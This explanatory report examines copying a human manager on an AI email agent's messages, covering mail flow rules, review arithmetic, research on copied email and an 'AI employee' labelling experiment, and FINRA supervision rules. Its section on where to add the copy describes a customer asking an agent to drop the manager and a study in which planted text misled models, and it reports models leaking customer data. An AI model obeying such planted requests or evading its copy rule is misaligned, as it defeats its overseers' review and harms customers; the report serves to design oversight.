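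Finally, a copied manager doesn't see emails the agent didn't send. In *Human-in-the-Loop Agents*, a guide on AgentMail's blog, Perera describes a demonstration in which AgentMail rejected an agent's reply to an everyday question because the customer's address wasn't on the list of permitted recipients. The agent logged the error and succeeded on its next run, after someone added the address. Until then, the customer had no answer, and a copied manager would have received nothing. To find such cases, the shop has to look for incoming emails without a reply.

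### Visible copies, blind copies, digests and shared mailboxes

The shop could also collect the day's emails into one message for the manager, or send the copies to a mailbox that several people can read.

| Arrangement | When the manager can see an email | What the customer sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible copy (CC) | At once | The manager's address | Many customers' answers will go only to the agent |
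| Blind copy (BCC) | At once | No sign of the manager | The customer can't reach the manager |
| Daily digest | Up to a day later | No sign of the manager | Some mistakes are a day old |
| Shared mailbox | Whenever someone looks | Depends on whether the copy is CC or BCC | Perhaps nobody looks |

Visible and blind copies differ most when the customer replies. The coffee machine customer might reveal the mistake by writing back, "Thank you, I was worried that five months was too long." By default, that reply goes only to the sender, the agent. The manager will also see it if the copy was visible and the customer chooses "reply all". If the copy was blind, the customer's email program doesn't have the manager's address, so the manager won't see the reply unless the shop also copies incoming mail.

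A blind-copied manager who chooses "reply all" sends their comment to the customer and reveals that they were reading the emails. Resnick describes three ways for email software to handle blind copies, one of which removes the BCC line from every copy, including the manager's. The manager then gets an email addressed to a stranger, with no sign of why it arrived.

A digest sent at 5 p.m. would still leave the manager about two days to stop a refund that the shop pays after three days. It could also include internal notes, which a copied email can't because the customer reads the same text as the manager. The shop's software could put the refunds first, print the purchase date and the 30-day limit beside each one, and list the customers who had received no reply. But if a language model wrote the digest, it could leave out the important detail, as dashboard summaries can.

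A shared mailbox keeps 200 emails a day out of the manager's own inbox and lets a colleague check them when the manager is on holiday. OneSignal, which sells messaging software, lists archiving customer email in a shared inbox as a common use of BCC. It warns that the person copied sees the full personalised message, and advises against copying password resets, login links or other emails containing sensitive data. The risk of exposing such data grows with the number of people who can open the mailbox.

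### Why the mail system should add the copy

In AgentMail's example, the manager gets a copy only because the request includes the manager's address. AgentMail's *Reply To Message* lists CC and BCC as optional, so whatever prepares the reply has to add the address each time. AgentMail's *Reply All Message* documents a separate command for answering everyone on an email, and the command's listed fields don't include CC or BCC. If the customer has written only to the agent, a reply sent with that command won't reach the manager. The manager is unlikely to notice, because they also receive nothing when the agent hasn't sent any replies.

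If the agent is responsible for copying the manager, customers also have some influence over whether that happens. A customer could write, "This is private, please reply only to me", and the agent might drop the manager from its reply. Nobody appears to have tested that exact request, but agents do follow instructions they find in other people's text. Sadon and colleagues planted misleading text in company records, and all 19 models followed it at least once, in 266 runs altogether. Nylas advises companies to enforce email policy outside the model, since "you can't trust the model to police itself".

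One safer arrangement is to have ordinary program code, which the agent can't change, add the manager's address to every request. Perera keeps the rules for reviewing emails in such code so that a change to the agent's instructions can't bypass them.

Letting the mail system add the copy is safer still, because the rule then applies however the agent's software prepared the message. Microsoft's *Mail flow rules (transport rules) in Exchange Online* explains that mail flow rules act on messages in transit. According to Microsoft's *Mail flow rule actions in Exchange Online*, a rule can add the sender's manager as a CC or BCC recipient. Google's *Add Gmail routing settings* describes a similar option for outgoing mail, which administrators can limit to particular senders. Office 365 for IT Pros' *How to Use an Exchange Mail Flow Rule to BCC Messages* (2021) describes mail flow rules as the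 best overall method and suggests applying the rule to a list of senders. A shop with several agents could then add a new one to the list without editing the rule.

These rules can fail quietly too:

- Exchange can add the sender's manager only if the company directory names one, and that entry may well be blank for an agent's mailbox.
- Google's changes can take up to 24 hours to work. An agent that starts immediately could send a whole day's emails without a copy.
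- A rule covers only the mail that passes through that system. If the agent sends through AgentMail's servers, a rule in the shop's Exchange account won't apply, and the shop will have to add the address in its own code.

Comparing the number of emails the agent sent with the number of copies that arrived would expose all three problems.

### How many mistakes a copied manager might repair

At 40 seconds each, reading 200 copied emails takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2 hours 13 minutes a day. Few managers will have that much time. As an illustration, suppose the manager opens 60% of the copies, notices 30% of the errors in those emails and corrects half of the errors noticed in time. These figures are invented, and no study of managers copied on an agent's emails provides better ones. The share of errors repaired is:

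0.60 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.09, or 9%

If four of the 200 emails are wrong, the manager repairs an average of 0.36 errors a day, or about one every three days. The table varies one of the three figures at a time.

| Figure changed | Starting value | Errors repaired if it rises 10 points | Errors repaired if it reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies opened | 60% | 10.5% | 15% |
| Errors noticed in opened emails | 30% | 12% | 30% |
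| Noticed errors corrected in time | 50% | 10.8% | 18% |

The share of errors the manager notices is the lowest of the three figures, matters most here, and is the hardest to guess. If it were 13.6%, the detection rate of the testers who approved Claude Code's commands, the manager would repair about 4% of all errors. At the 54% rate from the Magentic-UI experiment, the manager would repair about 16%. Neither group was reading emails, so these rates are not forecasts.

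Opening every copy would raise repairs from 9% to 15%, but it would increase daily reading time from 80 to 133 minutes. Checking the order behind each email might do more to help the manager notice mistakes, but at two minutes per email, checking just the 120 copies the manager already opens would take four hours a day.

Eighty minutes of a manager's time at $24 an hour costs $32 a day. Dividing that by the 0.36 errors repaired per day gives about $89 per error, which is worth paying to stop a $240 refund but not to correct most typing errors.

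The shop can't use AgentMail's open tracking to measure what share of copies the manager opens, because AgentMail puts one tracking image in each message, not one for each recipient. It records an opening when either the customer or the manager opens the email, and doesn't identify which of them did. The shop would have to count from the manager's own mailbox.

### Mistakes that a second email can't undo

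The figure for errors corrected in time is an average over very different mistakes. If the agent tells a customer that the returns counter opens at nine when it opens at ten, the manager can send a one-line correction, and the mistake does no harm unless the customer has already set off.

Disclosed personal data is much harder to deal with. The shop may have two customers with the same name, and the agent might send one of them the other's home address and order history. A manager who notices a minute later can apologise, ask the recipient to delete the email and warn the other customer, but the recipient may already have read it. If the manager can correct 90% of the wrong opening times they notice but none of the disclosures, copying them on emails fixes about 16% of all wrong times (0.60 × 0.30 × 0.90). Reading more carefully would raise that percentage but wouldn't reverse any disclosures.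 The copy also puts the same personal data in another mailbox.

In the tests by Sadon and colleagues, 18 of the 19 models sent sensitive data to the wrong audience at least once, and this happened in 249 runs altogether. Results varied a lot between kinds of work. Claude Opus 5.5 had a violation of some kind in 3 of 36 runs on confidential fields and planted documents, but in 12 of 18 on refunds and order support. GPT-6 Astra had the opposite pattern, with violations in 12 of 36 and 0 of 18. A company can't assume that an agent that handles refunds well will also keep customers' data private.

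Nylas recommends letting agents send email without review only when a mistake can be corrected afterwards, as with order confirmations and routine status replies. It advises keeping a person involved in anything that commits the company to money, contracts or a legal position. By that standard, the shop could copy the manager on replies about opening times but should hold refund emails as drafts for review.

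### Copying everything in the first week

Copying a manager on a new agent's emails is easy to set up, since it takes only one extra address or one rule. Each copy counts as an additional email, according to OneSignal, so the shop might pay for 400 emails a day instead of 200. That expense is usually small compared with the manager's time. The copies also form a record outside the agent's control, as long as the agent can't access the manager's mailbox. If the copy is visible, a customer the agent isn't helping has a person's address to write to.

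The manager also learns how the agent behaves, including its tone and the promises it tends to make. In five working days it sends 1,000 emails, about 20 of them wrong. If the manager opens 60% of the copies and notices 30% of the errors in them, they will notice 18% of all errors, or three to four that week. The shop can use those examples to work out which rule or instruction to fix, even if it is too late to correct the emails.

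A week in which the manager notices no errors is harder to interpret. If each of the 20 errors has an independent 18% chance of being noticed, the chance that the manager misses them all is 0.82²⁰, or about 2%, so such a week would be fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 2%. But if the agent makes only two errors in 1,000 emails, the chance that the manager misses both is 0.82², or 67%. The calculation fails if the agent keeps repeating a mistake that doesn't show in its emails. For example, it could grant late refunds for months, and the manager wouldn't be able to tell from the copies.

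For the first week, AgentMail suggests copying a person on every email and letting the agent send by itself only to approved recipients, with all other emails held as drafts. After that, it recommends letting the agent send routine emails without review. Nylas is much stricter. It calls for at least 14 days in which the agent only writes drafts, and considers the company unready if even one draft would have been wrong to send. The shop's agent would write 2,800 drafts in that time and get about 56 wrong. To have an even chance of passing, it would need an error rate of about 1 in 4,000. That standard is excessive for emails about opening times, though perhaps not for emails containing personal data. Both periods are vendors' rules of thumb, and neither company cites an experiment to support its choice.

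A time limit makes sense because the amount of reading doesn't shrink. Reading every copy takes about 11 hours in the first five-day week and would take more than 550 hours over a year of 250 working days. Perera recommends giving an agent more freedom one category at a time, once reviewers have consistently approved its drafts in that category without changes. The shop could stop copying the manager on questions about opening times after a good first week, but keep holding refunds until the reviewer rarely has to correct one.

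## How being copied affects attention, responsibility and trust

Copying a manager on an agent's emails helps only if the manager reads them closely and feels responsible for the commitments in them. A search found no experiments on managers copied on an AI agent's emails, so the evidence on both points is indirect. Most of it comes from emails between people. In the closest experiment involving AI, managers were asked to check documents, and some were told that an "AI employee" had written them.

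### Fewer people reply when others could

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency to act less when others could act instead. Psychologists studied it face to face for decades before testing for it in private email in two experiments. Barron and Yechiam (2002), in *Private e-mail requests and the diffusion of responsibility*, emailed people to ask whether a university had a biology faculty. They sent some of the emails to one person and others to five. People addressed alone were more likely to reply and gave more helpful replies.

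Blair, Thompson and Wuensch (2005), in *Electronic Helping Behavior*, varied how many people appeared to have received an email asking for help. A student working with them emailed 400 graduate students at one American university to ask for the library's web address, with two deliberate spelling mistakes to make the message look hasty. The address line showed the recipient's name alone or with 1, 14 or 49 invented names, and the wording of the email matched ("one of the 15 of you"). Each version went to 100 students.

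| Other recipients | Students who replied |
|---|---|
| 0 | 38% |
| 1 | 33% |
| 14 | 14% |
| 49 | 14% |

The gap between the 38% and 33% reply rates could easily be chance. According to some theories of group behaviour, two people each feel half the responsibility. If replies had followed that rule, adding one other name would have cut the rate to about 19%. Listing 49 other names had no more effect than listing 14. Students who replied gave about as much help however long the list was, so the extra names seem to have affected only whether students replied.

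The effect doesn't always appear. Blair and colleagues describe a study by Lewis and others in which survey invitations went to groups of the same four sizes, and response rates didn't differ. Surveys need many respondents, so even people addressed alone may have assumed that others had received the invitation. In another survey study, nearly 17% of people contacted individually opened the questionnaire, compared with 6% of mailing-list members. Among those who opened it, however, mailing-list members were more likely to finish (50% compared with 36%). Overall, about 6% of the people contacted individually and 3% of the mailing list completed the questionnaire.

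Naming one person in a request may reduce the delays that occur in larger groups. In a study of 400 chat rooms, Markey (2000) found that requests for help took longer to get an answer when more people were present, but this relationship nearly disappeared when the request named one person.

### How far this applies to one copied manager

The shop copies only one manager, and the only other recipient is the customer, who has little reason to correct a mistaken refund in her favour. Blair and colleagues cite older research in which bystanders who were unable to help didn't discourage others from helping. A manager who knows that nobody else will catch the mistake may therefore feel as responsible as the students who were addressed alone.

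Even those students mostly ignored the email, though, and it contained a direct question. A manager copied on a refund email has less reason to respond, because it contains no question for them. But the manager also has more reason to act, because they are paid to look after the shop, whereas the students owed a stranger no help. The 38% therefore can't be used to estimate how often a copied manager will act.

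The email experiments are more relevant if the shop copies two managers or uses a shared mailbox. Suppose one manager alone would act on 38% of the emails that need correcting, but each would act on only 33% when two are copied. If the two act independently, the chance that at least one acts on a given email is 1 − 0.67², or about 55%. If they always act on the same emails, the chance is 33%, slightly worse than with one manager. The true figure is probably between 33% and 55%, because two people who never open the order will both overlook a late refund, but one may spot a rude sentence that the other skimmed past.

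People in groups can also fail to act because they take others' silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. Blair and colleagues discounted this explanation for their study because their email plainly asked for help. It could matter more with copied emails. If two managers are copied on the email about the coffee machine refund and neither comments, each may conclude that the other has checked the refund.

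Delay may also make people feel less responsible. People who reach the scene of an accident late feel less responsible for helping than those who arrive early. Blair and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that an old email might have the same effect because the recipient assumes somebody has already dealt with it. The shop's manager, who opens the 9:01 email at two in the afternoon, could easily make that assumption.

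### Opening a copy without reading it

There is little research on how people read copied mail. The *State of Email Report 2019* (2019) from Hiver, which sells email software, says that copied messages make up 8% of the average inbox and that people reply to 19% of them. Hiver calls this rate "meager", though the report gives a lower rate, 16%, for all the emails people open.

Replies are a poor measure of attention, since a manager who reads a correct refund email has no reason to answer it. Hiver's figures are more useful for judging volume. It estimates that an employee receives about 180 emails a day. At 8%, about 14 of those would be copied messages, and the shop's agent would add 200 more.

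*Learning to Ignore* (Kong, Zhu and Konstan, 2021) studied the bulk emails that organisations send to their staff. Their writers judged success by how many recipients opened the emails, but recipients often opened a message and quickly discarded it without reading the details. Copied emails differ from bulk announcements, but they also arrive in large numbers and mostly concern other people's work.

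A manager who skims can therefore look diligent in the shop's own statistics. In the earlier illustration, the manager opened 60% of the copies and noticed 30% of the errors in them. Skimming would lower the share of errors noticed, which the shop can't measure from the mailbox, without changing the share of copies opened. Dissanayake and colleagues similarly warn that neither a programmer's activity nor their confidence alone shows whether they are really overseeing an agent.

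### Copying the boss to cover yourself

People also copy their managers to protect themselves. For *The Snowball of Emails We Deal With*, Machili, Angouri and Harwood (2019) collected 100 email chains from one multinational company in Greece and interviewed the staff who wrote them. When the financial controller sent department managers the deadline for the annual budget, he copied two senior managers because, he explained, "I need to cover my back."

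Once everybody had the message, Chris felt that anyone who found it unclear was responsible for asking. Machili and colleagues point out that sharing information this way also spreads responsibility, and that some recipients may not know what the sender expects of them. The same could happen in the shop if the owner sets up the copying rule and feels that somebody is now checking the refunds, while the manager assumes the agent is handling them correctly. Nobody would then open the order, even though neither person is being careless.

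People can also infer what they are responsible for from whether they are copied. In another email chain, staff deciding what to do with pharmaceutical products that would soon expire left the products' line manager, Maria, out of part of the discussion. "Shouldn't I have been copied in too? I'm responsible here," she told the researchers. If the shop stops copying its manager on refunds after the first week, it should say who will check them from then on. Otherwise, the manager may reasonably assume that somebody else is doing it.

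Chris copied the bosses on his first email and wrote it in careful paragraphs because, he said, "the bosses are watching too". His reminder on the day of the deadline, which he didn't copy to them, read "Reminder budget today". Copying in bosses may therefore change how human staff write emails. But this example comes from one company's correspondence, and a more formal email isn't necessarily more accurate.

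### Colleagues feel less trusted

Copying a supervisor also affects the other people in the exchange. *Transparency and Control in Email Communication* (Haesevoets, De Cremer and colleagues, 2021) reports six studies of "felt trust", or how much employees feel that others trust them.

| Study | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | Copying made communication seem more transparent but also more controlling |
| 2 and 3 | Employees felt least trusted when the supervisor was always copied |
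| 4 | Feeling less trusted made the organisation's whole climate seem less trustworthy |
| 5 (workplace survey) | Feeling less trusted went with lower psychological safety |
| 6 (workplace survey) | Feeling less trusted went with a culture of fear |

Psychological safety is people's sense that they can speak up or admit a mistake without being punished. The experiments involved 594 working adults and the surveys involved another 345, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *CCing boss can create 'erosion of trust'*. Cambridge Judge Business School (2017) reports that the results held for both Western and Chinese employees.

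The experiments are good evidence that constant copying makes people feel less trusted, although in at least some, participants imagined the emails instead of exchanging them. The surveys are weaker evidence about cause, because a culture of fear could lead people to copy the boss more often, as Chris did to protect himself. The studies also measured feelings, so they can't show whether the copied supervisors caught more mistakes.

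In *How the use of cc, bcc, forward, and rewrite in email communication* (2020), Haesevoets, De Cremer and McGuire found that recipients judged people who used blind copying to be less moral and less fit to lead a team than people who copied others openly. Giving a common reason for the blind copy didn't improve these judgments. It is not unusual for employees to discover that a colleague has used blind copying.

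Cambridge Judge Business School's *Avoid bcc'ing the boss* (2018) recommends sending the supervisor a separate, rewritten update. The 2020 paper only partly supports this advice. People considered rewriting an email more moral than blind copying, but rewriting harmed the sender's standing as a possible team leader about as much.

### Which effects could carry over to an AI sender

The effects on attention and responsibility are the most likely to carry over to emails from AI agents, because the copied manager is still human. A manager can skim an agent's emails or leave them to a colleague just as easily as emails from a person.

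Copying a manager probably doesn't make an agent write more carefully, because an agent, unlike Chris, has no career to protect. If the mail system adds the manager's address after the agent has written its reply, the copy can't affect the wording. An employee who knows the boss will see an email may check it first, and the shop loses that possible benefit with an agent. Instructions that mention the manager might change what an agent writes, but none of these studies tested that.

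The loss of trust depends on who receives the email. If a company's agent reminds employees about late expense claims and always copies their supervisor, those employees are in much the same position as the people Haesevoets and colleagues studied, and they may well feel less trusted. They might mind less if they know a rule adds the copy automatically, since no colleague chose to involve the supervisor. Or they might blame the company, as the fourth study suggests people do.

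Customers are a different case because the manager isn't their supervisor. Seeing the manager's address on the email might reassure the coffee machine customer that a person is available if something goes wrong. If she discovered a blind copy, she might think less of the shop, but she wouldn't be judging whether the agent would make a good team leader. Research on colleagues therefore can't show how customers react to either kind of copy.

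### Managers checking an "AI employee"

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested how managers check work they believe an AI produced. They first surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said their organisation's leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said AI agents appeared on a chart of the company's staff or workflow. About a week later, 857 returned for the experiment, and 813 passed an attention check.

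They had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing planted errors. Human resources managers received job descriptions and finance managers received budgets. Within each field the documents were identical, but the researchers randomly varied what they told the managers about the author:

- an AI tool that the manager had recently started using
- ALEX-3, an "AI employee" that had reported to the manager for six months and appeared on the department's chart
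- Alex, a human employee in the same position

Two measures describe how well the managers did. Recall is the share of real errors they flagged, in other words the detection rate. Precision is the share of their flags that marked a real error. The paper's main score, F1, combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The managers checking an AI tool's work were experienced and regularly reviewed documents of this kind, but they missed more than half of the errors. On average, their precision was almost exactly 70% and their recall almost exactly 41%. A manager would get those scores, and an F1 of 0.52, by flagging 10 passages in a document set with 17 errors and being right about 7 of them.

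In the sample as a whole, the label made no measurable difference. Recall for the AI employee's work was 0.3 percentage points lower than for the AI tool's, with a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to +4 points. The result changed when Wiles and colleagues separated managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on a chart:

| | Recall, AI tool | Change with "AI employee" | Change with human employee |
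|---|---|---|---|
| No AI agents on a chart | 42% | +1.5 points | −1.7 points |
| AI agents on a chart | 37% | −7.1 points | +5.3 points |

In the statistical model, the effect in the second row (−7.1) is the sum of the label's estimated effect where no AI is on the chart (+1.5) and the estimated extra effect where AI is on the chart (−8.6). The extra effect is statistically significant at the 5% level.

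In *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, a summary for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Krass writes that managers were most careful when they believed a human had done the work. The March 2026 draft doesn't support this for managers in general, because their average recall was practically the same for the human employee as for the AI tool.

### Why some reports give 16% and others 18%

According to the draft, the "AI employee" label reduced error catching by 16% in the subgroup with AI on the chart. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), which summarises the researchers' *Harvard Business Review* article, gives 18% and doesn't mention the subgroup. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, also reports the effect as if it applied to managers generally.

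A revised version of the paper appeared in July 2026. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports that the revision still gives 16% and still limits the effect to managers with AI agents on their charts. None of these sources explains the discrepancy, but the two figures probably measure different things.

The 16% figure is the fall in F1, from 0.44 to about 0.37, so it also reflects false alarms. Recall alone fell 7.1 points, from 37% to about 30%. That is a 19% drop, but it would be 18% from a baseline of 39%, so a small adjustment to the baseline could produce the figure in *Harvard Business Review*.

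The missing subgroup matters far more than those two percentage points. If 23% of the 713 managers who submitted reviews had AI on their charts, the subgroup contained about 164 people, or roughly 55 for each label. An effect that appears in a group of that size, but not in the full sample, needs to be replicated before companies rely on it.

Wiles and colleagues checked whether having AI on the chart was a proxy for some other difference. They split the managers by daily use of AI, by firm size and by whether they worked in technology, and none of these splits showed the same pattern. But the researchers didn't decide which companies put AI on a chart. Their experiment shows that the label affected managers already working in such companies, but not that adding the refund agent to the shop's staff chart would make its manager less careful.

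Some managers also missed the label. Only about 76% of those in the AI tool group correctly identified the author afterwards, so the experiment may understate the effect of a label that people see every day.

### Passing the work to somebody else

The managers could also ask for another person to review the documents. When asking carried no penalty, 97% of the AI tool group asked. In a second version, asking gained them three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost them three if they had caught more, and only 46% asked.

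In the subgroup with AI on the chart, the "AI employee" label raised that share by 22 percentage points from 50%. Matthew Kropp, a co-author of the paper, described this to Rogelberg as "people sort of passing the buck". Wiles told HCAMag that managers were "kicking it down the road".

The paper's figures can be read more favorably. Wiles and colleagues also measured whether each manager made the choice that the ticket rules rewarded. In this subgroup, the "AI employee" label made that choice about 17 percentage points more likely. Managers who had caught few errors were right to ask for help, even if it created work for a colleague, because signing off anyway would have been worse.

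A second opinion can also help with a copied email if the manager asks for it soon enough. If the shop's manager forwards the coffee machine refund to the accountant on Monday afternoon, the accountant still has until Thursday to stop the payment.

### Who managers hold responsible

After the review, the managers divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents between themselves, their team, the AI system, the organisation's leaders and anyone else. These are the estimates for managers with AI agents on their organisation's chart:

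| Responsibility assigned to | AI tool | AI employee |
|---|---|---|
| The manager | 51 | 42 |
| The AI system | 19 | 27 |
| The manager's team | 21 | 24 |
| Leadership | 8 | 5 |

This shift is less certain than the fall in error catching, because the difference between this subgroup and the other managers was significant only at the looser 10% level. The experiment also doesn't show that managers caught fewer errors because they felt less responsible. The same label led to both changes, and either could have occurred without the other.

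The points measure perceived accountability, meaning who people feel should answer for a mistake. A company can discipline, retrain or dismiss a human employee, but it has no equivalent way to hold an AI system to account. Wiles and colleagues call the gap between the two an "accountability wedge". Krass reports that one manager's organisation has an agent called Kevin, and that people there respond to an error by asking, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" The question leaves out whoever configured Kevin and whoever was supposed to check its work.

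Wiles offered HCAMag an explanation based on whose name is on the work. She would read an email drafted by ChatGPT before sending it because it has her name at the bottom. By that reasoning, a manager who sends an agent's draft under their own name should feel more responsible than one who is copied on an email signed by the agent. This is a plausible argument for having managers send the agent's drafts instead of being copied on its emails, but the experiment compared labels on documents and did not test email signatures.

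The effect would be modest at the shop even if it carried over in full. In the earlier illustration, a manager with the subgroup's recall of 37% would repair about 11% of all errors (0.60 × 0.37 × 0.50), and one with a recall of 30% would repair about 9%. At four errors a day, the "AI employee" label would leave one extra error unrepaired roughly every 12 working days. Both repair rates are probably too high, since the managers in the experiment had clear instructions to review the documents and the copied manager has none.

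Wiles and colleagues recommend giving every agent a human owner who answers for its work, setting minimum standards for important reviews, and keeping second reviews from replacing careful checking. They didn't test whether a named owner catches more errors. Markey's chat room study offers some indirect support, since naming one person almost removed the effect of a crowd. A manager who accepts full responsibility for refunds still has to open the coffee machine order to see that this one is late.

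## How brokerages supervise employees' email

US brokerages have long had the same problem as the shop's manager. Their supervisors have to check what employees write to customers, but they can't read all of it and often see it only after it has been sent. Their regulator also requires them to prove that somebody checked. The employees are human, so the comparison with an AI agent is imperfect, but the public rules and penalties show in some detail how reviewing other people's email can go wrong.

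The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulator, writes rules for its member brokerages, inspects them, and can fine them or bar individuals from working for them. It was formed in July 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers combined with the parts of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated member firms.

### Approval before use or review afterwards

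FINRA's Rule 2210 sorts written messages by who receives them, as FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) explains:

| Type of message | Recipients | Check required |
|---|---|---|
| Retail communication | More than 25 retail customers within 30 days | A registered principal approves it before use |
| Correspondence | 25 or fewer retail customers within 30 days | The firm sets its own review procedures |
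| Institutional communication | Institutional investors only | The firm sets its own review procedures |

A registered principal is a supervisor registered with FINRA for that role. Some retail communications don't need advance approval, including posts on interactive online forums and messages that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products. But a brokerage holds most mass messages for approval before sending them, much as the shop could do with its agent's drafts.

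An email from a broker to one customer counts as correspondence. FINRA's rule *3110. Supervision* requires firms to have written procedures for reviewing correspondence. The procedures must identify complaints, customers' instructions, and messages involving money or securities. The firm decides, based on risk, how much of the rest to read. If it doesn't review all correspondence before it is sent, it must train employees in the procedures and check that they follow them.

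FINRA's predecessors once required brokerages to review all correspondence about soliciting or carrying out trades. They relaxed the requirement in 1998 because the growth of email had made it difficult to meet, according to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 07-59* (2007), a guide to supervising electronic messages.

For each review, the firm must record who did it, which message they read, the date, and what the firm did about any significant problem. Under the rule, "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review". This matters for copied email because the shop can count the copies its manager opens but not the ones they check. With a rule like FINRA's, a manager who stopped the coffee machine refund would leave an entry with their name, the email, Monday's date and "refund cancelled". As Bainbridge observed of plant operators, people can fill in a log without taking in what they write.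 The entry still identifies the reviewer, and a colleague can check the same email again.

In 2007, the rules required some brokerages to copy their legal and compliance department on emails between research analysts and other departments about the content of a research report. One danger was that colleagues would pressure the analysts. This requirement was much narrower than copying a manager on everything, since it covered one subject with a known risk and the copies went to people whose job was to look for that risk.

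### What a random sample includes

FINRA describes two main ways to choose which correspondence to read, one of which is random sampling. It sets no minimum percentage, but the amount has to be reasonable for the firm's size, business and customers. Many firms have settled on 1% to 2% of their emails, according to *Your System is Not Enough* (2020), a blog post from Behavox, which sells monitoring software. A firm can also read more of one person's email, for example if that person has a disciplinary record.

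The chance that a sample includes at least one bad message is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

Here s is the share of messages sampled and n is the number of bad ones. If a firm samples 10% of messages and five are bad, the chance of missing all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance of including at least one is 41%. That chance reaches 90% only if there are at least 22 bad messages.

A reviewer may miss the problem in a sampled message. If they recognise a share d of the bad messages they read, s in the formula becomes s × d. The table uses 30% for d, the figure invented for the earlier example of the copied manager.

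| Share sampled | Sample includes at least one of five bad messages | Reviewer recognises at least one of the five | Bad messages needed for a 90% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 1.5% | 230 |
| 2% | 10% | 3% | 114 |
| 10% | 41% | 14% | 22 |
| 50% | 97% | 56% | 4 |
| 100% | 100% | 83% | 1 |

The third column assumes the reviewer has a separate 30% chance with each message. If all five messages contain the same mistake and the reviewer doesn't know the rule it breaks, they will miss it no matter how many they read.

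At the shop, a 10% sample is 20 emails a day, which take 40 minutes to read at two minutes each. The agent makes four mistakes a day, and on average nine out of ten would go unread. Over a five-day week with 20 mistakes, however, the sample has an 88% chance of including at least one. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to learn that an agent keeps making a certain kind of mistake, but it is unlikely to stop any one mistaken refund.

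FINRA tells firms to consider how quickly a review loses its usefulness in their business. According to Behavox, FINRA generally expects reviews at least once a month. A reviewer who checked email monthly would find the coffee machine refund long after the shop had paid it.

### Word lists that flag messages

The other method is a word list, which FINRA calls a lexicon. Software searches every message for words or phrases that may indicate a problem, and a person reads some or all of the matches. FINRA advises firms to include industry jargon in the list, keep the list confidential, and check regularly whether it still works. It also recommends excluding standard disclaimers from the search, because software looking for "guarantee" would otherwise flag every email that ends with "firm does not guarantee".

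A word list can direct a reviewer to emails that are more likely to contain mistakes. Suppose 40 of the agent's 200 daily emails contain the word "refund", and three of its four mistakes are among them. A reviewer who read those 40 emails would see three mistakes, compared with an average of 0.8 in a random 40. But the list can't distinguish the coffee machine refund from the 37 correct emails, because they use the same words.

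FINRA warned in its 2007 guide that word lists can miss messages in other ways. The software of the time couldn't read encrypted files, and employees could send information in images or avoid suspicious words. The shop's agent has no obvious motive to evade a list, but a list would still miss its silent errors because they contain no suspicious words.

FINRA therefore suggests that firms consider combining the two methods. If the shop's reviewer read the 40 refund emails and a random 10% of the other 160, they would read 56 emails. They would have a 10% chance of seeing the fourth mistake, perhaps a customer's address sent to the wrong person, compared with no chance if they read only the refund emails.

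### A firm that reviewed email every week

Wilson-Davis & Co., a brokerage in Salt Lake City with about 36 representatives, used both methods in 2013. BrokeAndBroker's *Sonny Corleone At the Toll Booth* (2019) quotes the settlement document. One week, the firm's president, who was also its chief compliance officer, read 100 emails that the email provider had picked at random. The next week, he read messages containing any of 24 search terms the firm had chosen.

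In October 2014, FINRA began investigating a firm's former representative and obtained the person's emails. The emails pointed to possible fraud, according to Behavox, and FINRA then asked why the firm's own reviews hadn't found it.

In its summary of the settlement, FINRA (2019) concluded that the firm's methods were "ineffective and unreasonable given its business, size, structure and customers". The settlement gives several reasons:

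- The written procedures didn't describe what the reviews covered, how often they took place or who was responsible for them.
- The number of emails reviewed was too small and took no account of which people or offices had produced them.
- Most of the search terms flagged very few emails.
- Two terms produced the vast majority of the flags, and at least one of those two mostly flagged harmless messages.
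- The firm didn't test or change the list during the eight months FINRA examined.

The firm accepted a censure and a $32,500 fine on April 12, 2019, without admitting or denying the findings.

Wilson-Davis sampled 100 emails every two weeks, fewer than three per representative. If each representative sent or received 20 emails a working day, which is an assumption, the firm would have sampled about 1.4% of its 7,200 emails in that time. That would be within the 1% to 2% that Behavox describes as common, so a firm that sampled the usual percentage could still have fallen short of what FINRA considered reasonable.

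Bill Singer, who wrote the BrokeAndBroker article, objects that the settlement doesn't specify how many emails the firm should have read or what it would have found in them. He also finds FINRA's guidance circular, since it defines a reasonable sample as one of a reasonable size. His criticism is fair and limits what the case can show about detection. It is weaker for the word list, because the firm could have counted the flags for each term at any time and seen that most terms flagged almost no emails.

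### Emails that never reached a reviewer

Other settlements involved reviews that failed because of how firms selected the emails to read. One firm reviewed only 0.26% of its emails over about four years, according to Vigilant (2024), a compliance consultancy. A random sample of that size has a 1.3% chance of including at least one of five bad messages. The firm also used its own name as a search term, and the name appeared in almost every email. A reviewer learns as little from a match on such a term as from the outline "looked up order, issued refund, sent email".

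In another case, a firm changed its email server in January 2014 without testing whether messages still reached its review system. Mondaq's *Firm Settles FINRA Charges for Electronic Correspondence Failures* reports that about 6 million messages did not reach it. The fault affected more than three-quarters of the employees whose email the firm was supposed to review, and the firm didn't identify it until January 2019. The firm hadn't been watching for unusual changes in the number of emails arriving for review. The same kind of count would reveal a broken copying rule at the shop.

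At the brokerage group Raymond James, branch managers reviewed emails chosen by the representatives they supervised, according to Behavox's *FINRA Fine for Raymond James a Timely Reminder*. The firm adjusted the word list it used to flag emails only to reduce false alarms, not to catch new kinds of problem. Letting an AI agent choose which emails to copy to its manager, as the representatives chose theirs, would create a similar weakness, even though the agent has no misconduct to hide.

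### A proposal to relax advance approval

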